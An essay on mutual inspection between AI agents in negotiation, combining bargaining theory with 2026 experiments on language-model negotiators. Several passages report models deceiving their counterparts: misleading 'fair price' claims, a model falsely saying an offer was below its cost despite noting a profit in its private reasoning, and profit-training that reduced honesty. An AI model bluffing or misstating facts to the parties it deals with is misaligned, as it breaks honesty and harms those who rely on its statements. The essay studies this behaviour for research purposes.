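# Mutual Inspection Between AI Systems as a Source of Bargaining Information

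## What each side hides in a negotiation, and how inspection could reveal it

In mutual inspection, two AI agents that are about to bargain examine each other instead of relying on what each says about itself. Each may examine the other's code, trained weights or internal activity, or run a copy of it. Economists and political scientists have long studied how secrets prevent deals that would benefit both parties, and computer scientists have studied games between programs that can read one another. AI agents connect these two lines of research because an outsider can in principle inspect software directly, which nobody can do with a human negotiator's mind.

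Every negotiator has a *reservation value*, the worst deal it would still accept rather than walk away or fight. A shopper who can buy a bag of rice elsewhere for $2 will not pay more than $2 for it. If the seller could get $1 elsewhere, any price between $1 and $2 leaves both better off. But each knows only its own limit. An agent's *private information* is what it knows about its own strength, costs or aims that the other side does not. A *bluff* is a false claim of greater strength or a higher reservation value, made to get a better deal.

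### Why rational opponents fight

The standard account of how private information leads to conflict comes from political science. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two states sometimes go to war when both can foresee the losses and should therefore prefer to agree on a division beforehand.

Suppose A and B dispute a good of size 1, A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost them *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. A can expect *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from war and B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>, so both do better than war under any division that gives A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so it exists whenever fighting costs something, provided that the good is divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake. In Fearon's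 illustration, two players dispute $100, war costs each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning. War is then worth $30 to each, and every split from 31–69 to 69–31 is better for both.

The two sides may not see the range if they disagree about who would win. If both feel certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. But two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so their disagreement means that at least one knows something the other does not. Both could gain by pooling what they know, and Fearon's main question is what stops them.

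Each side also wants a good deal, which gives it a reason to bluff. In Fearon's model, B can make any announcement it likes before A makes its demand. If A demanded less after a tough announcement, every B would make one, whether willing to fight or not, and A would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves that when only B knows its cost of war, and A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. An announcement carries information only if it involves a costly step that a weaker B would not want to take, such as mobilising troops, and steps like that can themselves make war more likely.

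On 18 July 1914, the German secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but such warnings did little to change minds in Berlin.

Japan had another reason to stay silent in 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, so the two sides' estimated chances of winning added up to more than 100 percent. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Assurances alone would not have persuaded the Russians, and explaining convincingly how Japan meant to win would have given away the plan. Inspection has the same problem, since evidence that persuades an opponent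 may also help that opponent in a fight.

Fearon finds that leaders often revise their view of how willing an opponent is to fight, but he knows of no clear case in which they lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning because the opponent stood firm. For states, secrets about resolve may therefore matter more than secrets about strength. The balance could be different with AI. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a bargaining model to conflict between people and AI with broadly human capabilities. It attributes failures of information to the difficulty of measuring what AI systems can do, their uninterpretability, and differences in how AIs and humans analyse information.

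### A worked example

Agents A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and fighting costs each of them 10. B is either strong or weak, and only B knows which. A makes one final offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

| | B is strong | B is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, as A sees it | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B's chance of winning a fight | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Least that B accepts | 60 − 10 = 50 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
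| What A expects from a fight | 40 − 10 = 30 | 70 − 10 = 60 |
| Shares for B that both prefer to a fight | 50 to 70 | 20 to 40 |

Only two offers make sense for A. If it offers 50, both types accept and A keeps 50. If it offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, while a strong B fights and leaves A with 30, for an average of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60. Any offer in between gives a weak B more without persuading a strong B to accept. So A offers 20. War follows 40% of the time and destroys 20 in total, so the average loss is 8.

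A is right to gamble, because the gamble gives it more on average than the safe offer. It would switch to the safe offer only if it thought the probability that B is strong was above 0.6. A strong B can't change A's offer just by saying it is strong. If A believed that claim and offered 50, a weak B would gain 30 by making it too. Both types would therefore make the claim, and A would still put the probability that B is strong at 0.4.

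Now suppose A could see which type it faced. It would offer 50 to a strong B and 20 to a weak one, never fight, and average 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. The improvement of 8 equals the amount that fighting wasted. A gets all of it because A makes the final offer, so a strong B still ends with 50 and a weak B with 20. In this simple version of the game, B gains nothing by letting itself be inspected unless the two agree to share the gain.

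The same gamble appears in Fearon's model, where B's cost of war can take any of a continuous range of values. Write *H* for the probability that B's cost lies below a given level and *h* for the corresponding density. When A claims a share *x*, B fights if its cost is below *x* − *p*. Claiming slightly more gains A a little in all the cases where B gives in, which have probability 1 − *H*(*x* − *p*). In the few cases that tip over into war, A loses *x* − *p* + *c*<sub>A</sub>. A's best claim, unless it lies at one end of the scale, balances the two:

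(*x* − *p* + *c*<sub>A</sub>) · *h*(*x* − *p*) = 1 − *H*(*x* − *p*)

If A's own cost of war is small enough, its best claim always leaves some risk of war.

### What a better procedure can and cannot fix

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) shows that there is little room to remedy this with a fairer procedure than a single final offer. The setting is a seller with one object and a potential buyer, each knowing only what the object is worth to itself. If the two values are independent and spread continuously over overlapping ranges, no procedure can meet all three of these conditions without outside money: honest reporting is in each side's interest, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more.

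The result covers every form of bargaining because of the revelation principle. In any bargaining game, a broker could ask both players for their true values, play the strategies they would have settled on, and reach the same outcome. Neither player would have a reason to lie to the broker. To prove the result, it is therefore enough to rule out procedures in which neither player has a reason to lie.

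When both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the subsidy needed is 1/6, which equals the entire expected gain from trade. Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure completes a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. In one simple game that achieves this, both sides name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. A seller whose value is *v* asks for 2*v*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer whose value is *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12. So if a seller who values the item at 0.30 asks 0.45 and a buyer who values it at 0.50 bids about 0.42, they don't trade, even though trading would gain them 0.20 in total. Seven in sixteen of the worthwhile trades fail this way, but these are the ones with the smallest gains, so the loss is about 16% of the possible gains.

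The theorem does not apply to the worked example, where B has only two types. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a case with values at a few separate points where a fixed price works perfectly. A rule that always gives B 50 would also work here. Both types of B would accept it, and A would get 50, which is better than the 48 it expects from fighting a B of unknown type. A refuses only because having the last word lets it gamble for 60. The waste of 8 therefore requires both B's secret and A's power to exploit its position, whereas secrets alone are enough to cause waste when values are continuous and overlap. Inspection targets the secrets directly in both cases.

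### Do language models bluff?

AI agents do mislead each other in negotiations, though so far with little profit. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain over cheap groceries and household goods, with the same model on both sides. Each agent was told its own reservation price, and in some runs one agent also knew the other's. GPT-5.2, one of the five, scored these informed agents for honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against the agent's own interest). Their averages fell between 1.0 and 1.3, roughly the score for statements that are technically true but misleading. In one run, a seller that could accept as little as $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price".

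The uninformed agents scored 2.3 to 2.7 out of 4 for credulity, so they were more trusting than Fearon's A would be, but they still got the larger share in all five models. They tended to open with demands beyond the other side's limit, and the informed agents conceded. The experiment has little bearing on how often bargaining breaks down, because a worthwhile deal existed in every run and at least 97.5% of runs ended in one.

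Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more in these negotiations. It got better prices but became less honest. Its honesty score fell by 0.35 points when it trained as a buyer and by as much as 0.72 when it trained as a seller. One trained seller pushed the average price above what the goods were worth to the untrained buyer. The study trained only one small model, and the absolute scores depend on which model judges, but the direction of the results held under two judges and across four price levels. Developers who reward agents for good deals will probably see more bluffing.

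### Where an agent's limit is to be found

To read B's reservation value, an inspector has to know which part of B to examine. An agent built on a language model has several parts. Its *source code* is the ordinary program that feeds text to the model and carries out the actions the model selects. The *weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes internally while processing a particular input. The *context* is everything the agent receives at run time, such as instructions, memory and documents, and is not in the weights.

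In present experiments, a negotiator's limit is usually in the model's context. The bargaining prompt in *Who Should Know What?* (2026) contains the line "Your private cost is", followed by a number. An inspector with all of the model's weights would not find the number there, since sellers and buyers use the same weights. The inspector would need to see the context, or the activations while the model processes it.

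Weights still matter, because they shape how an agent acts on its instructions. In experiments with Qwen3-8B, one trained version sent almost the same bland pleasantries as the original but made offers past the other side's limit. The prompt had not changed, so reading the instructions and messages would not have revealed the tougher bargaining.

An agent may also have no stored reservation value before it has to choose. An agent told to get the best terms it can may work out what is acceptable only when an offer arrives, and may respond differently to two wordings of the same offer. B's limit of 50 in the worked example is calculated from a 60% chance of winning and a cost of 10, and B need not have stored the result. The reservation value is then a summary of how the agent would respond to many offers, so finding it requires making the agent respond.

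There are four broad ways for A to learn about B:

- Test it. A sets B tasks and judges its strength from the results.
- Read it. A studies B's code, weights, activations or context. *Interpretability* is the name for methods of working out what a model knows, wants or will do from its weights and activations.
- Run it. A takes a copy of B, offers it 20, then 30, then 50, and sees what it refuses. A need not understand how the copy works.
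- Receive a proof. B supplies cryptographic evidence for one statement, such as "my limit is at least 50", and reveals nothing else.

### Programs that read each other

Theorists have studied an extreme case in which each side reads the other's entire program before acting. They usually use the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

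Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other program's text and then picks a move. One such program is "if the other text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect". If both players submit it, both get 3. If a player submits anything else, the other program defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. A pair of programs that read each other's text is a *program equilibrium* when neither player can gain by switching to a different program.

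The identical-copy program is fragile, since one extra blank line in either text turns cooperation into defection. It also solves a different problem from A and B's, because the players in its game know all the payoffs from the start but lack a way to bind themselves. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that research on mutually transparent agents had neglected private information. They extend that research to agents that reveal a fact only if the other side is bound to an agreed use of it.

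### What could keep AIs from inspecting each other

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) asked whether very capable AIs, which they call artificial general intelligences (AGIs), would avoid such problems on their own. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the part of the series most relevant to inspection, builds on Fearon to classify the ways in which agents that maximise expected utility can still reach an outcome when they would all prefer another.

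| Cause | What happens |
|---|---|
| Private information that stays private | A does not know how willing or able B is to fight, and gambles |
| Inability to commit | Both prefer peace, but one of them would later have reason to break it |
| Indivisible prize | Only a lottery could divide it fairly, and the agents cannot hold one |
| A bad equilibrium | A better stable outcome exists, but the agents settle on a worse one |
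| Miscoordination | Each commits to a demand while unsure of the other's, and the demands clash |
| Fear of punishment for cooperating | An agent defects because it suspects the other side punishes cooperative programs |

Clifton considers the bad equilibrium unlikely and the fear of punishment implausible. Inspection mainly helps with private information and with commitment, where A could check that B's promise is built into B's program. Agents could still miscoordinate, because they will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. The table leaves out agents that lose nothing from conflict, such as one that values harm to its opponent for its own sake. Inspection might expose such an agent, but there would be no deal for the two sides to find.

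In the hopeful case, AIs could copy themselves and let their counterparts examine the copies until satisfied. If full disclosure would leave an agent dangerously vulnerable, the copies could inspect one another and report only what the bargain requires. For A and B, that might be the single word "strong" or "weak". Both approaches depend on the copies being genuine.

Clifton gives three reasons why inspection may still fail, one of which is strategic pressure. Opaque agents might be able to design transparent successors, but if the work is slow and difficult, an agent that takes it on could fall behind a rival. This seems most likely early on, when several AI systems are gaining power at once.

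AIs could also become able to start a destructive conflict well before they can examine an opponent's inner workings or build a successor. In between, they might handle secrets and promises little better than human governments do.

The last is a limit on computation, which more skill might not remove. An agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that no short description captures it, and the other side could learn it only by simulating what the agent would do in one situation after another, which would take a lot of computation. It may also be hard to verify that the other side has disclosed its actual private information. Clifton has in mind complex civilisations of the far future, but a language-model agent that works out the worst deal it would accept only when an offer arrives already poses a small version of the problem.

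## Choosing which facts to reveal

A single fact about B can help A bargain better if it changes what A does next. Five kinds of fact could matter in a dispute like theirs.

| Fact about B | Decision of A's that it changes | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Some deal benefits both sides | Whether to go on bargaining | None, since A already knows this |
| B's reservation value | How much to offer | A offers 50 or 20 |
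| B's chance of winning a fight | Which of B's demands to refuse | A should hold out for at least 30 against a strong B and 60 against a weak one |
| B's cost of fighting | How much to offer, if A also knows the odds | If fighting cost a strong B 30 instead of 10, A could offer 30 |
| Commitments B has already made | Which offers are pointless | If a weak B has bound itself to refuse less than 35, an offer of 20 starts a fight |

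The first fact doesn't help A, because some deal is always better than a costly fight. It matters more in trade, where the buyer may value the goods at less than they cost the seller.

When A makes the final offer, it needs to know only B's reservation value. Whatever the odds of winning a fight, offering exactly that much leaves A 20 better off than fighting, because A avoids losing 10 itself and keeps the 10 that B would have lost. If B makes the final demand instead, A needs to know the odds. Suppose B demands 50. A should agree if B is strong, since a fight would bring A only 30, and refuse if B is weak, since a fight would bring it 60. A can't tell which is the case from B's reservation value alone, because a value of 20 could belong to a weak B that loses 10 by fighting or to a strong B that loses 40.

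Commitments are unusual in that B can gain by revealing them. If a weak B has bound itself to refuse any offer below 35, an A that knows this will offer 35, since it keeps 65 and expects only 60 from a fight. An A that doesn't know offers 20, B refuses, and they fight. But if B had bound itself to refuse any offer below 50, an A that knew B was weak would rather fight, since a deal would leave it with at most 50.

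B can also choose whether to reveal its exact limit or only a bound, such as "at least 45", and cryptographic methods could in principle prove either one. Whether B should reveal anything depends partly on what agents do with a fact once they have it. Recent experiments with language models test this for trade, so they cover the first two facts in the table but not fighting or commitments.

### Bargaining with hidden values

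Agents that don't know whether a deal is possible can miss a good one or agree to a bad one. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five models haggled over 600 listed goods in every pairing of buyer and seller, making 15,000 negotiations. For 200 of the goods, no price could benefit both sides, and neither agent knew which ones.

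When a good deal was possible, the models failed to reach one in about 2% to 14% of cases, depending on the model and its role. When none was possible, sellers sometimes sold at a loss. The worst seller, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, did so 2.3% of the time on average, but 11.5% of the time when the buyer was o3, a more aggressive OpenAI model. GPT-4.1 knew its own costs, so it could have avoided these losses without learning anything about the buyer. Still, proof that no deal was possible would have ended the talks before o3 could apply pressure.

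Newer models seem to need this protection less. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested thirteen models against a simulated trader that follows fixed rules. Each model had 600 negotiations in which no mutually acceptable deal was possible. Twelve models never agreed to a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus agreed to one once. But the simulated trader may be less persuasive than o3.

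Agents also reveal their limits by the way they bargain. In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer. It gave up 67% of its remaining room in an average round and ended with 24% of the gains from trade. As a buyer, o3 gave up 47% per round and ended with 47% of the gains. It also closed 98% of its deals, compared with 86% for Gemini. Conceding quickly shows the seller how much the buyer can pay, so the seller can still infer a limit that was withheld from an inspection.

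Other agents misstate their limits, and this can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. In one negotiation from Erdogan and colleagues' *Who Should Know What?*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was selling GPT-5.1 an item that cost Claude 22.4 and was worth 26.6 to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 offered 25. Claude replied that this was below its cost, although it had noted a profit of 2.6 in its private reasoning. GPT-5.1 concluded that the cost was probably a little above 25 and made a last offer of 26. Claude again said this was below its cost and refused, so both got nothing. If GPT-5.1 had been able to see the cost, Claude would have had no false claim to maintain.

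### How much detail helps

That negotiation comes from a larger experiment on how much agents should know about each other. Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in three kinds of market. In the main runs, each model dealt with other instances of itself and was instructed to maximise its own gain. The prompts contained either no information about the other side's values, a coarse fact about them, or the exact numbers.

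In the bargaining market, a buyer and a seller had two, four or six messages in which to agree on the price of one item. The coarse fact was that "a verifier confirms that a mutually profitable price exists". Both sides also knew that values and costs ranged from 20 to 100. Erdogan and colleagues scored each outcome by multiplying the two sides' gains, a measure called the Nash product. If the seller gets a share *s* of the total gain, the score is

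4 · *s* · (1 − *s*)

An even split therefore scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.36, and a failure to agree scores 0.

With six messages and only the coarse fact, xAI's Grok 4.7 reached agreement 80% of the time. Those agreements scored 0.89 on average, or 0.71 overall when failures count as zero. With exact values it always agreed, but the score fell to 0.17 because the side that made the first offer usually took most of the gain. Sellers got 98.7% of the gain when they made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did. GPT-5.1's results with four messages were similar. Exact values raised its agreement rate from 70% to 93% but lowered the average score of its agreements from 0.84 to 0.24.

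Whether this result is bad depends on why the facts are being revealed. The Nash score penalises lopsided deals as well as failed ones. If A in the worked example offered each type of B exactly its limit, the outcome would score 0 even though nobody fought. Grok 4.7 lost one deal in five without the exact values and none with them, which is an improvement for someone who mainly wants to prevent a breakdown. But a B that expects to gain almost nothing has little reason to reveal its limit.

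More time to bargain protects the side that goes second. With two messages, the opener makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, as A does. In this setting, exact values raised a GPT-5.1 seller's share from 69% to 97% when it opened and cut it from 27% to 0.4% when it responded. With six messages, the second side can refuse and propose something else. Under exact values, Claude Opus 5.5's agreements scored an average of 0.24 with two messages and 0.92 with six. Exact values with six messages improved the overall score of seven of the ten models, all except GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7.

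The size of the possible gain also matters. Erdogan and colleagues also paired four of the models with one another. When the gap between cost and value was 15 or less, all six pairings scored higher with exact values than with the coarse fact, because a narrow range of good prices is hard to guess. When the gap was more than 35, the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 scored lower with exact values.

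Revealing exact values did the most harm in auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price without seeing anyone else's. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and a pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. The coarse fact here was a ranking of buyers by value and sellers by cost. When the agents saw exact numbers instead, sellers set asking prices further above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine. Total gains fell for nine of the ten models. Claude Opus 5.5's share of the possible gains fell from 95% to 64%, and Grok 4.7's from 97% to 62%.

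The auctions still matched buyers and sellers so well that the agents would have collected over 99% of the possible gains if every worthwhile match had led to a trade. But deals failed because each side could see how much the other could give up, tried to claim much of it, and had no chance to revise its price. In Clifton's classification, this is miscoordination. Revealing the values made it worse, though it removed another cause of failed deals.

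In the third market, two agents swapped resources that they valued differently, and the coarse fact was the other side's ranking of those resources. With two resources, the ranking was enough for several models to find nearly the best swap. Exact values then mostly helped them propose swaps that brought them more but reduced the combined total. In markets that gave the second agent more opportunity to do this, GPT-6 Sol made 1.5 such counteroffers per negotiation instead of 0.6. The second agent gained 11 percentage points of the possible total, and the first lost 22. Models that had done poorly with the ranking, such as Claude Sonnet 5, did better with exact values.

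In the table, results with the coarse fact are to the left of each arrow, and results with exact values are to the right. For trade and auctions, the figures are percentages of the maximum total gain.

| Model | Bargaining score, six messages | Trade, two resources | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 → 0.57 | 97 → 88 | 99 → 91 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 → 0.83 | 98 → 91 | fell |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | rose | 72 → 86 | 94 → 92 |
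| Claude Opus 5.5 | rose | fell | 95 → 64 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.71 → 0.17 | fell | 97 → 62 |

With ten resources, a ranking was no longer enough, because some transfers reduced the total gain and an agent could not tell which ones without knowing how much the other side valued each resource. With exact values, all ten models proposed better swaps. Nine also achieved higher total gains, while GPT-6 Sol's stayed about the same. GPT-5.1's total gain rose from 64% to 80% of the maximum. This comparison covers only six basic markets, but the reason for the result is general. Each side needs to know more about the other to find a good deal when the deal is more complicated.

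Another option is to give the exact values to a third party. Erdogan and colleagues used another instance of the same model as a mediator, which proposed the swap with the highest total gain and let both agents accept or refuse. All four models they tested this way did best when the mediator had exact values, coming close to the maximum, but did better with the coarse fact than with exact values when the agents negotiated directly on the same markets. People also seem willing to use such an intermediary. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) found that 87% of human pairs accepted the revised deal a model proposed after questioning each side in confidence.

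In all of these markets, the prompts gave the agents true facts about each other, so no agent had to inspect another or consider whether a reading was wrong. The experiment therefore shows how agents use such information, but not whether inspection could supply it. The models also ran at a low reasoning setting and might handle exact values better at a higher one.

### Does the better-informed side gain?

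In the worked example, A gains 8 on average by learning B's type. Language models often fail to benefit from such knowledge. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran grocery negotiations in which the better-informed agent got the smaller share. The uninformed agent opened with a demand beyond the other side's limit about two-thirds of the time, compared with 5–7% when both sides knew everything. Not knowing the other side's limit had the same effect as committing to a tough position.

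Most of this effect came from the offers themselves. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues let two GPT-5.2 agents see only each other's prices, without written messages, an uninformed buyer lost about half of its advantage, while an uninformed seller kept nearly all of it.

Knowing what the other side cares about does not reliably help either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some runs, one or both agents received a list of the other's priorities. The informed agents understood the list well, and by the middle of a negotiation, roughly 70% of the preferences they attributed to the other side were correct.

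Informing only the seller raised the buyer's average result by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044, on a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (an agent's ideal deal). The share of failed talks rose from 13% to 22%. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but sellers did not get the gain that theory predicts. They tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. The final price also depended more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

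Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix this by making agents name a concession and a matching demand before each offer. The deals became no more efficient, and among informed agents the share of failed talks rose from 13% to 20%. These results come from one model, Qwen3-235B, with a repeat on DeepSeek-R1. A list of priorities also does not reveal the worst deal an agent would accept. That limit is easier to act on, at least for an agent that makes the final offer.

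Some models fail because they are unsure of the facts and others because they cannot use them. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes using a simulated trader with a hidden reservation value, degree of urgency and bargaining style. They compared a model's ordinary results with its results when the prompt gave the correct probabilities of each hidden trait, based on the conversation so far, and when the prompt gave the traits themselves. They measured all the results against a near-optimal strategy they had computed for this trader.

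Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the probabilities closed only 1% of the gap between its usual results and the computed strategy, while giving it the true traits closed all of it. For Grok 4.20, the probabilities closed 18% and the true traits closed the rest. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, recovered only about 2% even with full information. This matters for inspection design because a reading of B's internals will often yield a probability, such as "80% likely to be strong", and some capable models get little use from one. A trader with fixed rules is also easier to exploit than a real opponent, which might change its behaviour once it realised how much A knew.

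*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, found that more capable models generally captured more of the available gain and were less likely to sign contracts that lost them money. Training can also teach a model to use what it knows. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer that knew the seller's limit, while the seller did not know the buyer's. The trained model pushed the price down by about 45% of the distance between the two limits.

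Training has drawbacks besides the loss of honesty. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and total gains fell by as much as 14% of what was available. Bergemann and colleagues found that training Qwen3 models on example negotiations roughly doubled their share of the gains but also made them close fewer deals. Further training by trial and error restored the deal rate but lost some of the gains. Even so, an agent that reveals its exact limit today should not count on its opponent being too unskilled to exploit it, since ordinary training for profit could remove that weakness.

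## Deciding whether to open up, and on what terms

If A knows B's exact limit, A can push B down to that limit, so B might prefer to refuse every inspection. But A will draw conclusions from a refusal, so B's safer choice depends on what those conclusions are and on what A has agreed to do with the facts it learns from an inspection.

### How silence becomes bad news

Economists have a standard argument that anyone who can prove a fact will end up revealing it, even if it's unflattering. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) traces the argument to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. The argument requires *verifiable disclosure*, meaning B can withhold a fact but can't fake one.

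Suppose B's chance of winning a fight is 60%, 50%, 40% or 30%, and A considers all four equally likely. Fighting still costs each side 10, and A and B customarily split equally the 20 that peace saves. B then gets its limit plus 10, which equals its percentage chance of winning. If A doesn't know that chance, it uses the average, 45%.

| Types that are still silent | A's offer to a silent B | What the strongest of them gets by proving its strength |
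|---|---|---|
| 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% | 45 | 60 |
| 50%, 40%, 30% | 40 | 50 |
| 40%, 30% | 35 | 40 |
| 30% | 30 | 30 |

The strongest type of B discloses because A would otherwise value it as average. That lowers the average for the rest, so the next strongest discloses too, and so on down. This process, called *unraveling*, ends with A treating any silent B as the weakest type. The rows are steps in an argument, not stages in time, so a B that follows the argument discloses at once.

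### Why some agents stay silent anyway

Unraveling stops early if proof is expensive. Suppose B must pay 6 for an inspection. The 60% type would then keep 54 and the 50% type 44, which is more than either would get by staying silent. The 40% type would keep only 34 if inspected but gets 35 by staying silent alongside the weakest type. It therefore stays silent, and A can't tell the bottom two types apart.

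A also learns less from B's silence if it doubts that B could prove anything. Suppose half of all Bs, whatever their strength, have no proof that A would accept. The 60% and 50% types disclose if they can. The silent group now includes strong Bs without proof, which raises its average to about 42, so the 40% type prefers silence to the 40 it could get by disclosing. A 60% type without proof fights, because its limit is 50 and A offers it only 42. AI agents could easily be in this position if, as Clifton expects, they can start a destructive conflict before they can examine each other.

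The argument also assumes that A adjusts its offer to every small change in its estimate. Titova and Zhang (2025) note in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that a good seller may not mind buyers confusing it with a worse one if the buyer's only choice is to buy or not. In an example from Shishkin and colleagues, a product's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer takes the product with an add-on if its expected quality is at least 3/4, takes the product alone if it is between 1/2 and 3/4, and otherwise buys nothing. A seller that profits only from the add-on can prove only that quality is at least 1/2, which makes the expected quality 3/4, so the buyer takes both. Sellers with quality above 3/4 would gain nothing by proving more, and those between 1/2 and 3/4 can sell the add-on too.

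If the product alone earns half as much as the full bundle, then in the seller's best equilibrium, qualities between 1/4 and 5/16 share a message with those above 11/16, while qualities between 5/16 and 11/16 use a different message. So a vague disclosure doesn't always mean a middling value. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in these games, and theory alone doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. But a seller whose profit depends only on what the buyer does can't earn less than it would under full disclosure, since it could always disclose everything.

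### What a strong B gains from proof

When A makes the final offer, as in the original example, a strong B ends with 50 whether or not it proves its strength, so it has no positive reason to open up. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses games like this, in which a receiver that learns the sender's type leaves the sender only its minimum. These games have many equilibria, and in some of them the sender does worse than if it had no evidence to show.

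If A put the probability of a strong B at 0.7 instead of 0.4, it would offer 50 to every B. If B could then prove its strength, a strong B would still get 50, so it may as well use the proof. But if A expects strong Bs to do so, it will assume that a silent B is weak and offer 20. The weak B loses 30 and the strong B gains nothing. A developer who doesn't yet know how strong its agent will be should therefore settle the terms before making the agent inspectable.

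The terms make a large difference to both sides. With the original probability of 0.4:

| Terms | Strong B gets | Weak B gets | A gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection, and A offers 20 | 50, by fighting | 20 | 60 |
| Inspection, then A offers B's limit | 50 | 20 | 68 |
| A gives 60 for proof of strength and 20 otherwise | 60 | 20 | 64 |
| Inspection, then an equal split of the saved 20 | 60 | 30 | 58 |

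A would reject the equal split because it averages 60 by gambling, even though the split looks fair and gives a strong B 10 more than it could get by fighting. Giving B 60 only if it proves that it is strong works better. This divides the average saving of 8 equally. A gains 4 on average, and so does B, because it gets the extra 10 only when it is strong, which is 40% of the time. A has to commit to these terms before it inspects B, because once it knows that B is strong, it would rather offer 50.

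### Inspectors who also find the weak point

Some facts are hard to show without exposing others. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war. The first doesn't know whether the second has a strong or a weak army. The second also has a weak point in one of two places, and any inspectors it admits to assess its army will find out which. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, work through the consequences. The first country makes the low offer if it puts the probability of a strong opponent below

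(*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub>) / (*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>)

where *p*<sub>S</sub> and *p*<sub>W</sub> are a strong and a weak opponent's chances of winning and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are the costs of war. For A and B, this is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, the same threshold as before.

Suppose B has a weak point of this kind. If A attacks the right place, A gains 5 and B loses 15. If A attacks the wrong place, A loses 8. A would lose 1.5 on average by attacking blind, so it doesn't. A strong B that refuses inspection fights and gets 50. If it admits the inspectors, A offers 50 and then attacks the weak point, which leaves B with 35. Strong Bs therefore refuse, so A can't take a refusal as a sign of weakness, and the wars continue.

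This problem could be severe for AI agents. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that an agent may be unable to reveal anything without sharing its source code or, if its network has no cleanly separated parts, all of its weights. An opponent could then search those weights for inputs that make the agent fail.

If B could prove its strength and nothing else, as cryptographic methods aim to allow, its weak point would stay hidden and unraveling would work again. But sometimes the fact worth proving is also the one that is dangerous to reveal. In another of their examples, a village's warriors camp somewhere on a mountain, and those higher up are tougher. The enemy will land paratroopers as close to the warriors as it can, while the village wants them to land high up, far from the village. Any proof that the warriors are weak also shows that they are close to the village. If war lowers each side's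 payoff by 0.1, villages disclose only if their strength is above about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The others, about 62% of cases, stay silent and end up fighting, even though they could disclose any part of what they know.

A contest can be wasteful for similar reasons. Suppose two firms bid for an item, the higher bidder wins, and both must pay what they bid. Each knows only its own value, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, neither discloses its value *s* and each bids *s*²/2. If their values are 0.8 and 0.6, they spend a total of 0.50 on an item worth at most 0.80. Both would do better if they disclosed their values and then the 0.6 firm bid nothing while the 0.8 firm bid a token amount. But a firm that disclosed first could not be sure that the other would keep to the plan.

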